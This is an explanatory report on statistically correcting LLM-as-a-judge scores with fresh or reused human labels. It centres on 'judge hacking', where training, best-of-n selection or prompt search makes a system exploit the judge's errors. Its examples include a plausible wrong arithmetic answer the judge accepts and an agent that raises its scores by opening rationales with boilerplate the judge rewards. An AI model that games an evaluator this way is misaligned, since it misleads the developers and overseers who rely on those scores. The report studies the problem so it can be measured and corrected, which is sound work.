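# Correcting automatic AI evaluation with human labels when systems are optimised against the judge

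## What is being estimated, and what it means to optimise against a judge

To measure how well AI systems do open-ended tasks, developers now routinely use one language model to mark the output of another, because a model can mark thousands of answers in minutes, while people are slow and expensive. This practice is known as LLM-as-a-judge, where LLM stands for "large language model". The judge makes systematic errors, which averaging over more answers does not remove. The usual remedy is to have people mark a small sample of the outputs too, then use that sample to estimate the judge's errors and correct its average. Epidemiologists have used similar corrections since at least the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. But AI systems, unlike patients, are often trained in some way on the judge that later marks them, and it is not obvious that the correction still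 works when they are.

### A judge, a thousand answers and two hundred human labels

Suppose a system answers 1,000 test questions. A judge (an automatic evaluator, usually a language model) marks every answer correct or incorrect. People then mark a random 200 of those answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses these sizes in its simulations and is also the source of the error rates below.

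A human label is a person's verdict on one output, and it serves as the standard that the judge is meant to match. This standard is partly a convention, because people disagree with each other. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or that some fixed procedure settles their disagreements. Under this assumption, the system's true score is the average human label it would get if people marked every output. Nobody observes the true score, because nobody pays for all those labels. The developer instead observes the acceptance rate, which is the share of outputs that the judge marks as correct.

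The judge's sensitivity is the share of correct outputs that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong outputs that it rejects. One minus the specificity is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. Suppose the sensitivity is 0.9, the specificity is 0.7, and 500 of 1,000 outputs are correct, so the true score is 0.50. On average the judge accepts 450 of the correct outputs and 150 of the wrong ones, which gives an acceptance rate of 0.60. With a million outputs the rate would still be about 0.60, because a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the judge's errors.

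In general:

acceptance rate − true score = (1 − true score) × (1 − specificity) − true score × (1 − sensitivity)

The first term is the wrong answers the judge accepts, and the second is the right answers it rejects. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, splits the gap between acceptance and accuracy in the same way. The two kinds of error cancel only by chance, which with the rates above happens at a true score of 0.75. A system with a true score of 0.25 gets an acceptance rate of 0.45, which is 20 points too high, and one with a true score of 0.90 gets 0.84, which is 6 points too low.

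The judge's errors also distort comparisons between systems. If two systems have true scores of 0.50 and 0.60, the judge scores them 0.60 and 0.66, so a ten-point difference shrinks to six. The order is right only because the judge makes errors at the same rates on both systems. If it is more lenient towards one of them, the order can flip. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) points out that the same arithmetic applies to judges that pick the better of two answers, with "people prefer answer A" in place of "correct" and a win rate in place of the acceptance rate.

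Each of the 200 human-labelled answers has a residual, which is the human label minus the judge's score. If both are 0 or 1, the residual is 0 where they agree, +1 where the judge rejected a right answer and −1 where it accepted a wrong one. In the running example, we expect about 10 residuals of +1, about 30 of −1 and 160 of 0. Their average is −0.10, which is the judge's bias with its sign reversed. The difference correction adds this average to the judge's average score. The misclassification correction instead estimates the true share of right answers from the judge's acceptance rate, sensitivity and specificity. Residuals also work for a judge that gives marks out of ten, but sensitivity and specificity require yes-or-no verdicts.

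### Why the errors can be exploited

Real judges make systematic errors, which are a more serious problem than random ones would be. Many judges are reference-free, meaning they see the question and the proposed answer but no answer key. Zhou argues that such a judge can only assess whether an answer looks correct, so there will be a region of plausible wrong answers that it reliably accepts.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example from a school arithmetic problem. Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model being trained correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 and wrote out the sum, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A judge several times the model's size accepted the answer, which read just like a correct solution and was wrong only in the last addition.

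Optimising against a judge can lead to what Wang calls judge hacking, where the judge's score rises through exploiting its errors rather than through better outputs. Neither the model nor the developer has to intend this. It only requires a process that keeps whatever the judge scores highly, and a judge that sometimes gives high scores wrongly.

### How a system comes to be optimised against a judge

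Here, an optimised system is one trained, selected, prompted or built so that a judge scores it highly. This becomes a problem for estimation when the same judge, or a closely related one, is later used to evaluate the system. These methods of optimisation leave different traces in the outputs.

The most direct way to optimise against a judge is reinforcement learning, with the judge's score as the reward. In group-relative policy optimisation, a widely used method, the model writes several answers to the same question, the judge scores each one, and training makes the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely. The score may come from a single question, such as whether the final answer is correct, or from a rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) describes the rubric version. Each prompt comes with a list of criteria, some with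 negative weights for bad behaviour, and the judge answers yes or no on each. The weights of the criteria marked yes are added up and divided by the total positive weight to give the reward. In Zhou's self-play set-up, a single model writes candidate answers, judges them, and trains to prefer the ones it accepted.

Since only differences within the group count, a question on which all eight sampled answers are wrong still produces a training signal, which pushes the model towards whichever wrong answer the judge scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, so it can change any aspect of the outputs on any kind of question, and it can produce kinds of wrong answer that the earlier model hardly ever wrote. Researchers commonly use the training judge for the final marking too. *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, both as the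 reward during training and as the judge on all four of its benchmarks. The main baselines also train on that judge, so no method has an obvious advantage, but none of the scores comes from humans.

Best-of-n selection draws n candidate answers from a model, without changing its weights, and gives the user the one the judge scores highest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the result to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to come from the bidder who most overestimated the item. Similarly, the answer with the highest score tends to be one whose quality the judge overestimated.

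Every candidate here is something the unoptimised system would have written anyway, but the judge's error rates on the returned answers can still change a great deal. Suppose that all the candidates for a question are wrong and that the judge accepts each with probability 0.3. If the judge's errors are independent, going from one candidate to eight, with the same model and judge, raises the chance that the system returns an accepted wrong answer from 0.3 to 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 0.94. The real figure would be lower because eight attempts at one question resemble each other.

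Automatic prompt search also keeps the weights fixed, but rewrites the instructions. Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, apply it to law exam questions. In each of six rounds, the system answers with the current prompt and the judge scores the answers. A model then critiques the answers that scored below a baseline and edits the prompt accordingly, and the prompt with the best average score goes on to the next round. Editing the prompt changes the style of every answer at once. A strict judge led to prompts full of prohibitions, such as a ban on adding facts that the question does not mention, while a lenient judge led to looser templates that allowed sections to be skipped.

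A style that earns higher scores from the judge may or may not reflect better work. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports a loop of this kind in document review, where the agent learned to open every rationale with boilerplate full of terms the judge rewarded. The agent's precision at finding defects did not improve, but its reasoning scores rose, and the increase looked the same as one from better reasoning. Teams do something similar by hand. *Causal Judge Evaluation: Calibrated Surrogate Metrics for LLM Systems* notes that many teams choose between models, prompts and settings by comparing judge scores. A team that tries twenty configurations and ships the one with the highest judge score has run a small prompt search.

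Filtering training data is less direct. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes a pipeline that generates pairs of instructions and answers, has a small judge model rate each pair from 1 to 5, and keeps those rated 4 or 5. *Probe to Act* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) filters in rounds for an agent that operates a web browser. The current model attempts tasks, a judge model discards the attempts it marks as failures, and the next version trains on the rest. In the running case, 450 of the 600 answers accepted by such a filter are right, so the training set improves from half right to three-quarters right. But the judge cannot distinguish the remaining 150 wrong answers from right ones, and the next model learns to imitate those too. On its main benchmark, *Probe to Act* uses a program to check the outcome of each task, which avoids the worst of the circularity of evaluating a model with the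 same judge that filtered its training data.

Finally, the judge can be part of the system. This is common in information retrieval, the study of search engines, because a language model that can grade a document's relevance can also rerank the results before the user sees them. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* lists the forms this takes: reranker, relevance feature, filter for training data, and source of training signal. A reranker changes only which documents are returned and in what order. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with BM25, an old keyword-matching method. If the relevant documents were defined as BM25's own top ten, BM25 would score perfectly, but nobody would take the score seriously. They add that the overlap can also be accidental, through shared training data or through heuristics that the system's builders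 didn't recognise as the judge's. A ranker trained on the judge's labels is in much the same position because, as *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) notes, it learns to produce what that judge labels relevant.

### A rising score is ambiguous

Optimising on a judge can still improve true quality. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.3 provides a lot of information, so optimising for what it accepts will often produce more correct outputs. Dietz and colleagues stress that reranking with a judge also improves search results as assessed by humans. Plesner and colleagues report that models trained on cheap, imperfect judges can also score better with separate, stronger judges, though those judges are also models and could make the same mistakes. Khalaf and colleagues find that in best-of-n, true quality can first rise with n and then fall while the judge's score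 keeps rising.

Suppose the developer in the running case optimises the system against its judge, and the acceptance rate rises from 0.60 to 0.75. This increase could mean several things.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Acceptance rate | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 500 | 500 | 450 | 150 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| After, if more answers are right | 750 | 250 | 675 | 75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
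| After, if wrong answers are more convincing | 500 | 500 | 450 | 300 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

In the middle row, the judge is as good as before and the system has improved by 25 points. In the last row, the system has not improved and the judge's false-positive rate has doubled to 0.6. A mixture of the two changes can also give 0.75, for example a true score of 0.60 with a false-positive rate a little above 0.5. People have to look at answers to distinguish these possibilities, because the judge's 1,000 marks are consistent with all of them.

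### Fresh labels and carried-over labels

Fresh labels are human labels on a random sample of outputs from the current version of the system under evaluation. Labels on two hundred answers that customers complained about aren't fresh, even if the answers are current, because the sample is far from random. Labels on last month's random sample are no longer fresh if the system has since been retrained, given a new prompt, or switched to a larger n in best-of-n, because those outputs came from a different system.

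Carried-over labels are human labels on the outputs of earlier or other systems that the developer reuses for the current one. Lee and colleagues note that human annotation is expensive enough that teams collect a set in advance and keep it fixed while new test data arrive. Fiedler studies the related habit of measuring a judge's error rates once and applying them to every model in a comparison. Dietz and colleagues worry about reuse in research, where a judge is validated on the systems that existed when the test collection was built and is then used to rank systems that work quite differently. Reuse is sound if a correction learned on one system's outputs stays unbiased on another's, a property this report calls transport.

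Once a system has been optimised against the judge, human labels collected beforehand may no longer correct the estimate. In the table, the earlier labels put the judge's sensitivity at 0.9 and its false-positive rate at 0.3, so an acceptance rate of 0.75 implies a true score of 0.75. That is correct for the middle row but 25 points too high for the last one, and the developer can't tell from the old labels which row applies. Labelling 200 answers after the optimisation would distinguish the two, because about 150 would be right in the middle row and about 100 in the last, give or take a dozen or so.

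## Theory: fresh random labels can correct any judge, at a price

Fresh labels are human labels on a random sample of the outputs being evaluated, which is enough to make the difference correction unbiased. The proof does not depend on the judge's quality, so the result holds even when a system has learned to exploit the judge. With a bad judge, though, the same number of human labels gives a less precise estimate.

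### Why the difference correction is unbiased

Suppose the system has produced M outputs and the judge has scored them all. Write Y for the human label on an output, whether or not anyone has collected it, and J for the judge's score. For every output, trivially,

Y = J + (Y − J)

and averaging over all M outputs gives

true score = average of J + average of (Y − J)

The developer can compute the average of J exactly. The average residual is unknown, because most outputs have no human label, but it is just the mean of a fixed list of M numbers. Suppose the developer picks n outputs by simple random sampling and has people label them. Every output has the same chance of selection, so the sample's mean residual equals the mean of the whole list, on average over all the samples that the developer might have drawn. Putting the sample mean in place of the unknown one gives the difference correction:

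corrected estimate = average of J over all M outputs + average of (Y − J) over the n labelled outputs

The first term is exact and the second is unbiased, so the sum is an unbiased estimate of the true score.

In this argument, only the choice of outputs to sample is random, so the judge's scores can be any numbers fixed before the sample is drawn. If a judge accepts everything, for example, J is 1 for every output. The average residual is then the human average minus 1, so the corrected estimate is the average of the human labels. Lee and Kim (2026), in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference*, prove more generally that under random sampling, a wrong predictor adds variance to the estimate but no bias.

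"Unbiased" here means that the estimate is right on average over possible samples, though the estimate from any one sample can be wrong. In this argument, the M outputs are the whole population. If they are a random sample of the system's outputs in use, the estimate is also unbiased for the system's long-run score, but drawing that sample adds sampling error.

Survey statisticians know this formula as the difference estimator. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) applied an equivalent correction to the automatic metrics of the time, such as BLEU, which scores a text by its word overlap with a reference. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea from averages to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. Most work on language-model judges now uses that paper's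 name for the method, often shortened to PPI.

### The same true score before and after optimisation

In this example, a developer optimises a system with a true score of 0.60 against its judge. The true score stays the same, but the system's wrong answers become much more convincing. The table gives the judge's error rates and the residuals to expect from 200 fresh labels each time.

| | Before | After |
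|---|---|---|
| True score | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Acceptance rate | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Right answers the judge rejected (residual +1) | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong answers the judge accepted (residual −1) | 16 | 56 |
| Average residual | −0.02 | −0.25 |
| Corrected estimate | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Before optimisation, the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel, so the raw acceptance rate is only two points too high. After optimisation, it is 25 points too high. The correction accounts for this change because the convincing wrong answers appear as often in the random sample as in the full set of outputs, and people mark them as wrong. This works even if nobody knows the judge has a weakness. If the developer had reused the old average residual of −0.02, the estimate would have been 0.83.

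### What the developer has to get right

Each output needs a known, nonzero chance of being selected for labelling. Suppose raters find long answers tedious and the developer quietly drops those from the labelling queue. The judge's errors on long answers then never enter the residuals, so the correction misses them. The plain average of the human labels would be wrong too. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) finds the same problem with housing data. When the chance that a label is missing depends on its value, every method the paper tries is biased, including the one that ignores predictions.

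The developer must also fix the system and the judge (its model version, prompt and any acceptance threshold) before drawing the sample. Optimising the system against the judge before then doesn't invalidate the correction, because it changes the values of J and Y but not how the sample is drawn. Labels already used to develop the judge or the system can't be used for the correction, because the judge's errors on those outputs may be unusually small.

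The labels have to measure what the developer cares about, because the correction only moves the estimate to the average human label. If the optimised answers also fool the raters into passing one wrong answer in ten, the estimate in the example settles at 0.64, and more labels of the same kind will not lower it. This matters more for an optimised system than for an ordinary one, since an answer that looks right to a language model may well look right to a hurried person.

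The judge has to return a score for every output, but real judges sometimes time out or produce unreadable text. Dropping those outputs would change the population. The developer can instead set a rule in advance, such as counting every failure as a rejection, because the proof allows any fixed score.

Evaluators often collect several answers to each prompt, and answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. A judge that accepts one wrong solution to a problem will probably accept another that makes the same mistake. If the developer samples prompts at random, with equally many answers to each, this clustering leaves the corrected estimate unbiased. But the usual variance formula assumes independent labels, so the interval around the estimate is too narrow. Suppose people label four answers to each of 50 prompts, and residuals within a prompt have a correlation of 0.5. The 200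 labels then carry as much information as 200 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 80 independent ones. The standard remedy is to average the residuals within each prompt and compute the variance from the 50 averages.

### Sampling some outputs more heavily than others

The selection chances don't have to be equal, provided the developer knows them. Write π for the chance that a given output gets a human label. The weighted form of the correction divides each residual by its π:

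corrected estimate = (1/M) × [sum of J over all outputs + sum of (Y − J)/π over the labelled outputs]

An output with π = 0.1 enters one sample in ten, and its residual is multiplied by ten when it does, so its average contribution equals its residual. *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing* (2026) describes this estimator and traces it to *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024), which proposes collecting labels where the model is least certain.

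In the optimised case above, the judge accepts 850 of 1,000 outputs and rejects 150. A developer who distrusts the acceptances might label 170 of the accepted outputs (one in five) and 15 of the rejected ones (one in ten). On average, 56 of the 170 accepted outputs are wrong and 3 of the 15 rejected outputs are right. The plain average of these residuals is −53/185, or about −0.29, which gives an estimate of 0.56. This is too low because the sample over-represents acceptances. Weighting the accepted outputs by 5 and the rejected ones by 10 gives a correction of (−56 × 5 + 3 × 10)/1,000 = −0.25, and the estimate is 0.60 again.

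Sampling outputs with unequal probabilities can give a more precise estimate from the same number of labels. According to *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026), the best π for estimating a mean is proportional to the root mean squared residual expected for each output. In the example this is 0.57 for an accepted output and 0.45 for a rejected one, so accepted outputs would ideally be labelled about 1.3 times as often as rejected ones. Very small probabilities are risky because each label then carries a large weight. If π were 0.01 for rejected outputs, a single right answer among those labelled would move the estimate by ten points.

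The developer rarely knows the ideal probabilities and has to estimate them. *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out that estimating them from the data under analysis creates dependencies that complicate the inference, and that using historical data avoids this. The developer can therefore safely use labels from before the optimisation to choose the probabilities π, since a poor choice widens the interval without biasing the estimate.

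### How much a label is worth

The developer could always ignore the judge and average the human labels, which is unbiased too. The judge is only worth having if it makes the estimate more precise. Suppose people label n outputs and the judge's average comes from N further outputs. The variances of the two estimates are then

human labels alone: Var(Y)/n

difference correction: Var(J)/N + Var(Y − J)/n

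Judge scores are cheap, so N can be large enough that the first term of the correction adds almost no variance. To be as precise as the corrected evaluation, a human-only one would then need Var(Y)/Var(Y − J) times as many labels, where Var(Y) is the variance of the labels and Var(Y − J) is the variance of the residuals.

With a true score of 0.60, the variance of the labels is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The variance of the residuals is the share of outputs on which the judge and the person disagree, minus the square of the average residual. Before optimisation they disagree on 14% of outputs, so the variance is 0.14 − 0.02² ≈ 0.140 and each label is worth about 1.72 labels used without the judge. Afterwards they disagree on 31%, so the variance is 0.31 − 0.25² ≈ 0.248 and each label is worth only about 0.97, which means the developer would have got a slightly more precise estimate by ignoring the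 judge's scores.

This happens because the correction subtracts the judge's scores on the labelled sample, which adds noise. The noise cancels only if the scores closely track the human labels. Song and colleagues show that, with few labels and many judged outputs, the correction does worse than human labels alone whenever Var(J) exceeds twice the covariance of Y and J. After optimisation, Var(J) is 0.1275 and twice the covariance is 0.12, so the condition is met.

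Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the judge a weight λ:

tuned estimate = average of Y on the labelled outputs + λ × (average of J on the other outputs − average of J on the labelled outputs)

The two averages in the brackets have the same expected value, so their difference is zero on average and the estimate is unbiased for any λ that the developer sets in advance. With λ = 1 it is the ordinary difference correction, and with λ = 0 it is the human average. The difference in the brackets shows whether the labelled sample happened to contain more outputs that please the judge than usual. If it did, and if the judge's taste goes with correctness, the human average is probably a little high as well, and the tuned estimate lowers it. The variance is smallest at

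λ = Cov(Y, J) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(J)]

For yes-or-no verdicts and a large N, this weight, λ, is the share of right answers among the outputs the judge accepts, minus the share among those it rejects. Before optimisation these shares are 87% and 16%, so λ is 0.71. Afterwards they are 67% and 20%, so λ falls to 0.47.

At the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

Var(Y)/n × [1 − ρ² × N/(n + N)]

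where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels. As N grows without limit, this tends to the human-label variance times 1 − ρ². Judge scores alone can never drive the error to zero, however many of them the developer collects. A label is then worth 1/(1 − ρ²). Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, turn this into a rule for planning studies: a predictor with ρ² = 0.5 halves the number of labels a study needs.

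| With unlimited judged outputs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Squared judge–human correlation, ρ² | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Best weight λ | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Value of a label, untuned correction | 1.72 | 0.97 |
| Value of a label, tuned correction | 2.00 | 1.13 |
| 95% margin of error from 200 labels, tuned | ±4.8 points | ±6.4 points |

Human labels alone would give a margin of ±6.8 points in both cases, so the exploited judge still helps, but only slightly. The developer would need about 350 labels instead of 200 to get back to ±4.8 points. With 800 further judged outputs instead of an unlimited number, each label is worth as much as 1.66 human labels alone before the judge is exploited, and 1.10 after.

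In practice the developer estimates λ from the same labels, which introduces a small bias that disappears as n grows. The tuned estimate is at least as precise as the human average in large samples, but it can be less precise with few labels because the estimate of λ is noisy. Song and colleagues cite a result for normally distributed data in which tuning improves precision only if the absolute correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.07 for 200. The optimised judge in the example has a correlation of 0.34, so it would exceed the threshold with 11 or more labels if the same formula held for yes-or-no data.

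### Why a judge seldom saves more than half the labels

Even an unexploited judge is of limited use when the system is as capable as the judge. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) study yes-or-no labels and verdicts. They prove that if the agreement rate, the share of outputs on which label and verdict match, is at least 0.5 but no higher than the system's true score, then ρ² is at most 0.5. The judge can therefore save at most half of the human labels.

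They compare the judge's agreement rate with the system's true score to express that the judge is no more accurate than the system. On a true-or-false test where the judge marks by answering the questions itself, the agreement rate is the judge's accuracy.

Their main proof maximises ρ² by calculus. They also give an argument for graded scores, and for yes-or-no verdicts a version of it fits in a few lines:

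1. Let b be the true score. Take all the outputs that received one particular verdict, and let c be the share of them that are right. Within this group the human label has variance c(1 − c). Averaging over the two verdicts gives the variance that the verdict leaves unexplained.
2. The larger of c and 1 − c is at least a half, so c(1 − c) is at least half of the smaller one. The smaller one is the error rate, within the group, of the best possible guess at the human label from the verdict.
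3. One way to guess is to trust the verdict, which fails at a rate of one minus the agreement rate. Another is to say "right" every time, which fails at a rate of 1 − b. If agreement is no higher than b, both fail at least 1 − b of the time. Reversing the verdict or always saying "wrong" does no better, because agreement and b are both at least a half.
4. The unexplained variance is therefore at least (1 − b)/2. The total variance is b(1 − b), so the unexplained share, 1 − ρ², is at least 1/(2b). A label is worth at most 2b, which is below two for any system that makes mistakes.

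For a system that is right 80% of the time, the ceiling is 1.6. Dorner and colleagues show that no other unbiased method using the same labels and verdicts can exceed it, because none has a lower variance than the tuned correction. Their proof uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimators. It covers methods that treat the judge as a black box, so a method that also used features of the prompts might do somewhat better.

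In the worked example, the judge's agreement rate is 0.86 before optimisation and 0.69 after. Both are above the true score of 0.60, so the theorem doesn't apply, and the value of 2.00 before optimisation is a coincidence. The theorem can start to apply if optimisation really improves the system, because its true score may then rise above the judge's agreement rate.

A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee savings either. If a system is right 95% of the time and a judge accepts 95% of outputs at random, the judge agrees with human labels on about 90% of outputs and has zero bias. But its verdicts carry no information, so each human label is still worth exactly one label. Dorner and colleagues also consider a two-way classification task in which the system gets right everything the judge does, and more. The judge then shares and accepts every mistake the system makes, and each human label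 is worth at most 1.125 labels.

Their measured savings are mostly smaller than the ceiling. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they replaced the answer key with the answers of GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3 70B and computed the best possible value of a label for several systems. This value was below two, often well below, except when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 chose the better of two chatbot replies, the value came close to two for some systems but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts consistently raised the value, but it still fell short of two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Splitting MMLU into its 57 subjects didn't help much. With Claude judging GPT-4, the value exceeded two in only six subjects.

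These models are old, but the theorem compares the judge with the system, so the same ceiling applies to a newer pair if the judge is no better than the system. Savings were also small with the metrics of 2018. Chaganty and colleagues saved only 7–13% of the cost of human evaluation with them, and proved that no unbiased estimator could have saved more. They wrote that savings were limited by both the metric and the wording of the instructions to human raters.

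The ceiling rises when the judge makes fewer errors than the system. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes a fraction ε as many errors, the ceiling becomes 2/ε, so a judge with half the system's error rate could make each human label worth up to four. A judge can have this advantage because checking a solution is often easier than finding one, and because some tasks have enough data to train a specialised judge. But optimisation against the judge erodes the advantage, because it favours the wrong answers that the judge is least likely to detect.

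### The misclassification correction with the same labels

Fresh labels also provide estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which the developer can put into the misclassification correction:

estimate = (acceptance rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the exact error rates, this gives 0.60 both times: 0.42/0.70 before optimisation and 0.15/0.25 after. The smaller divisor in the second case magnifies every error in the inputs. About 80 of 200 fresh labels fall on wrong answers, so the estimate of specificity is typically off by about five points. If that estimate is 0.35 instead of 0.30, the estimated true score rises to 0.67.

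Lee and colleagues compare the precision of this correction with that of a human-only evaluation that uses the same labels, assuming an unlimited number of judged outputs. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.854 for the correction to be more precise, and even then it is more precise only for true scores in a band around one half. When both are 0.90, the band runs from about 0.17 to 0.83, and when both are 0.95, from about 0.06 to 0.94. Of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous replies, none met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came close. On AlpacaEval, which they consider an easier task, GPT-4.1-mini met it.

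The threshold follows from rearranging their variance formula. With unlimited judged outputs, the variance of the misclassification correction is the human-label variance times (1 − ρ²)/ρ². This is smaller than the human-label variance only if ρ² exceeds 0.5, the same value as in the theorem of Dorner and colleagues. When the judge is no more accurate than the system, the misclassification correction therefore can't beat human labels alone, whatever the error rates. In the worked example, each human label used in the correction is worth 1.00 labels used alone before optimisation and 0.13 after.

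The failure on Chatbot Arena was thus specific to one estimator, and doesn't mean that those judges were useless. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the estimators when the labelled and unlabelled outputs come from the same population. For yes-or-no data and large samples, the tuned difference correction has the lowest variance, followed by the untuned one and then the misclassification correction. Maximum likelihood, which fits the true score and both error rates together, ties with the tuned correction. The misclassification correction is attractive because its error rates might be reusable when the true score changes.

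In the theory behind this ranking, the best way to use a verdict is to replace it with the share of right answers among outputs that got the same verdict. The best estimator averages these shares over all the outputs, then adds the average remaining error on the labelled ones. A yes-or-no judge has only two verdicts, and a straight line can pass through any two points, so a single weight λ is enough to match the best estimator. Marks out of five generally need a curve. In a simulation where the relationship between the judge's mark and true quality was far from linear, fitting a curve gave narrower intervals than tuning λ, and both methods kept their coverage.

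Chen and colleagues also simulated yes-or-no judges with sensitivity and specificity between 0.6 and 0.8. When the two rates were equal, the tuned correction typically gave intervals 35–55% narrower than the untuned one. When both were 0.6, the misclassification correction gave intervals roughly ten times as wide as the tuned one did. They also used 414 to 494 human votes from Chatbot Arena for each of three pairs of models, treating a random tenth as the labelled sample. The 90% intervals for a win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with the tuned correction, 0.35 to 0.44 with the untuned one, and 0.76 to 0.96 with the misclassification correction, which is nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. For the judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, sensitivity and specificity added up to between 1.14 and 1.46, where 1 is guessing and 2 is perfect. For win rates near one half, each human label combined with such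 a judge is as informative as about 1.02 to 1.3 labels without one, even though nobody had optimised the systems against these judges.

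## Theory: when labels from earlier systems can be reused

Fresh labels give an unbiased estimate even when a system exploits the judge, but the developer has to pay for a new set whenever the system changes. Reusing old labels is much cheaper. It works if some relationship between the judge's verdicts and the human labels is the same for the old outputs and the new ones, and each correction relies on a different relationship. The misclassification correction assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same, but optimisation can change them even when nobody changes the judge.

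### Deriving the misclassification correction

The acceptance rate is an average of the judge's sensitivity and its false-positive rate, weighted by the shares of right and wrong answers:

acceptance rate = true score × sensitivity + (1 − true score) × false-positive rate

= false-positive rate + true score × (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

A system that was always wrong would have an acceptance rate equal to the false-positive rate, and one that was always right would have an acceptance rate equal to the sensitivity. Other systems fall in between, and the true score is how far along that range they are:

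true score = (acceptance rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

This is the misclassification correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, written with the false-positive rate instead of the specificity.

The divisor is called Youden's index, or J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate. The formula has no solution when J is 0. In the worked example, J is 0.70 before optimisation. Chen and colleagues' large-sample theory for this estimator also requires the labelled outputs and the judged outputs to be independent samples.

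Sensitivity is measured only on right answers and specificity only on wrong ones, so the labelled set can contain a different share of right answers from the outputs under evaluation. The method also works for judges that give grades. A table of the probabilities that an output deserving one grade receives another replaces sensitivity and specificity, and the correction inverts this table. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 conference papers with six possible grades. The simulated judge gave "weak accept" to about 312 papers when 250 deserved it, and the correction, using 200 labels, brought the estimate down to about 265. But with six grades, the correction requires estimating 30 error rates instead of two.

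### What each correction needs to stay constant

Lee and colleagues compare five estimators for cases where the labelled outputs and the evaluated ones come from different sources. One, conditional calibration, replaces each verdict with the share of right answers among old outputs that got the same verdict. In the worked example, that share is 87% for accepted outputs and 16% for rejected ones.

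The table shows all five applied to two new systems, using labels from the old system (true score 0.60, sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.80) and ignoring sampling error. One gives more right answers than the old system, and the judge's error rates stay the same. The other is the optimised system from the worked example, whose wrong answers are more convincing.

| Estimator | What must stay constant | More right answers (true score 0.80) | More convincing wrong answers (true score 0.60) |
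|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate, uncorrected | Nothing, but the judge's two kinds of error must cancel | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Average of the old human labels | True score | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Difference correction | Average residual | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Conditional calibration | Share of right answers among outputs with the same verdict | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Misclassification correction | Sensitivity and specificity | 0.80 | 0.93 |

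Only the misclassification correction gives the correct estimate for the system with more right answers. The difference correction fails because the average residual depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. The judge's error rates haven't changed, but it has more right answers to reject and fewer wrong ones to accept, so the average residual rises from −0.02 to +0.04.

For the optimised system, the misclassification correction is the worst of the five. The old human average ignores the new system, so it is right only because the true score happens to be the same as before.

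The four estimators that use old labels can all be written in one form:

estimate = old human average + λ × (new acceptance rate − old acceptance rate)

The weight λ is 0 for the old human average, 0.71 for conditional calibration, 1 for the difference correction and 1/J, or 1.43, for the misclassification correction. Fiedler proves that if the judge's error rates are constant, 1/J is the only weight that gives an unbiased estimate for a new system. A ten-point improvement in the true score then raises the acceptance rate by only 10 × J points, so the developer has to divide by J to recover it. But in the optimised system, the entire 23-point rise in the acceptance rate comes from changes in the error rates, so the right weight would be zero and dividing by J increases the error in the estimate.

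### Why the same judge can have different error rates

Lee and colleagues say that their estimator stays unbiased under distribution shift. In their simulation, the evaluated system has a true score of 0.5, the labelled set's true score varies from 0.25 to 0.75, and the judge's error rates are the same for both. Of the five estimators compared, only the misclassification correction is unbiased throughout.

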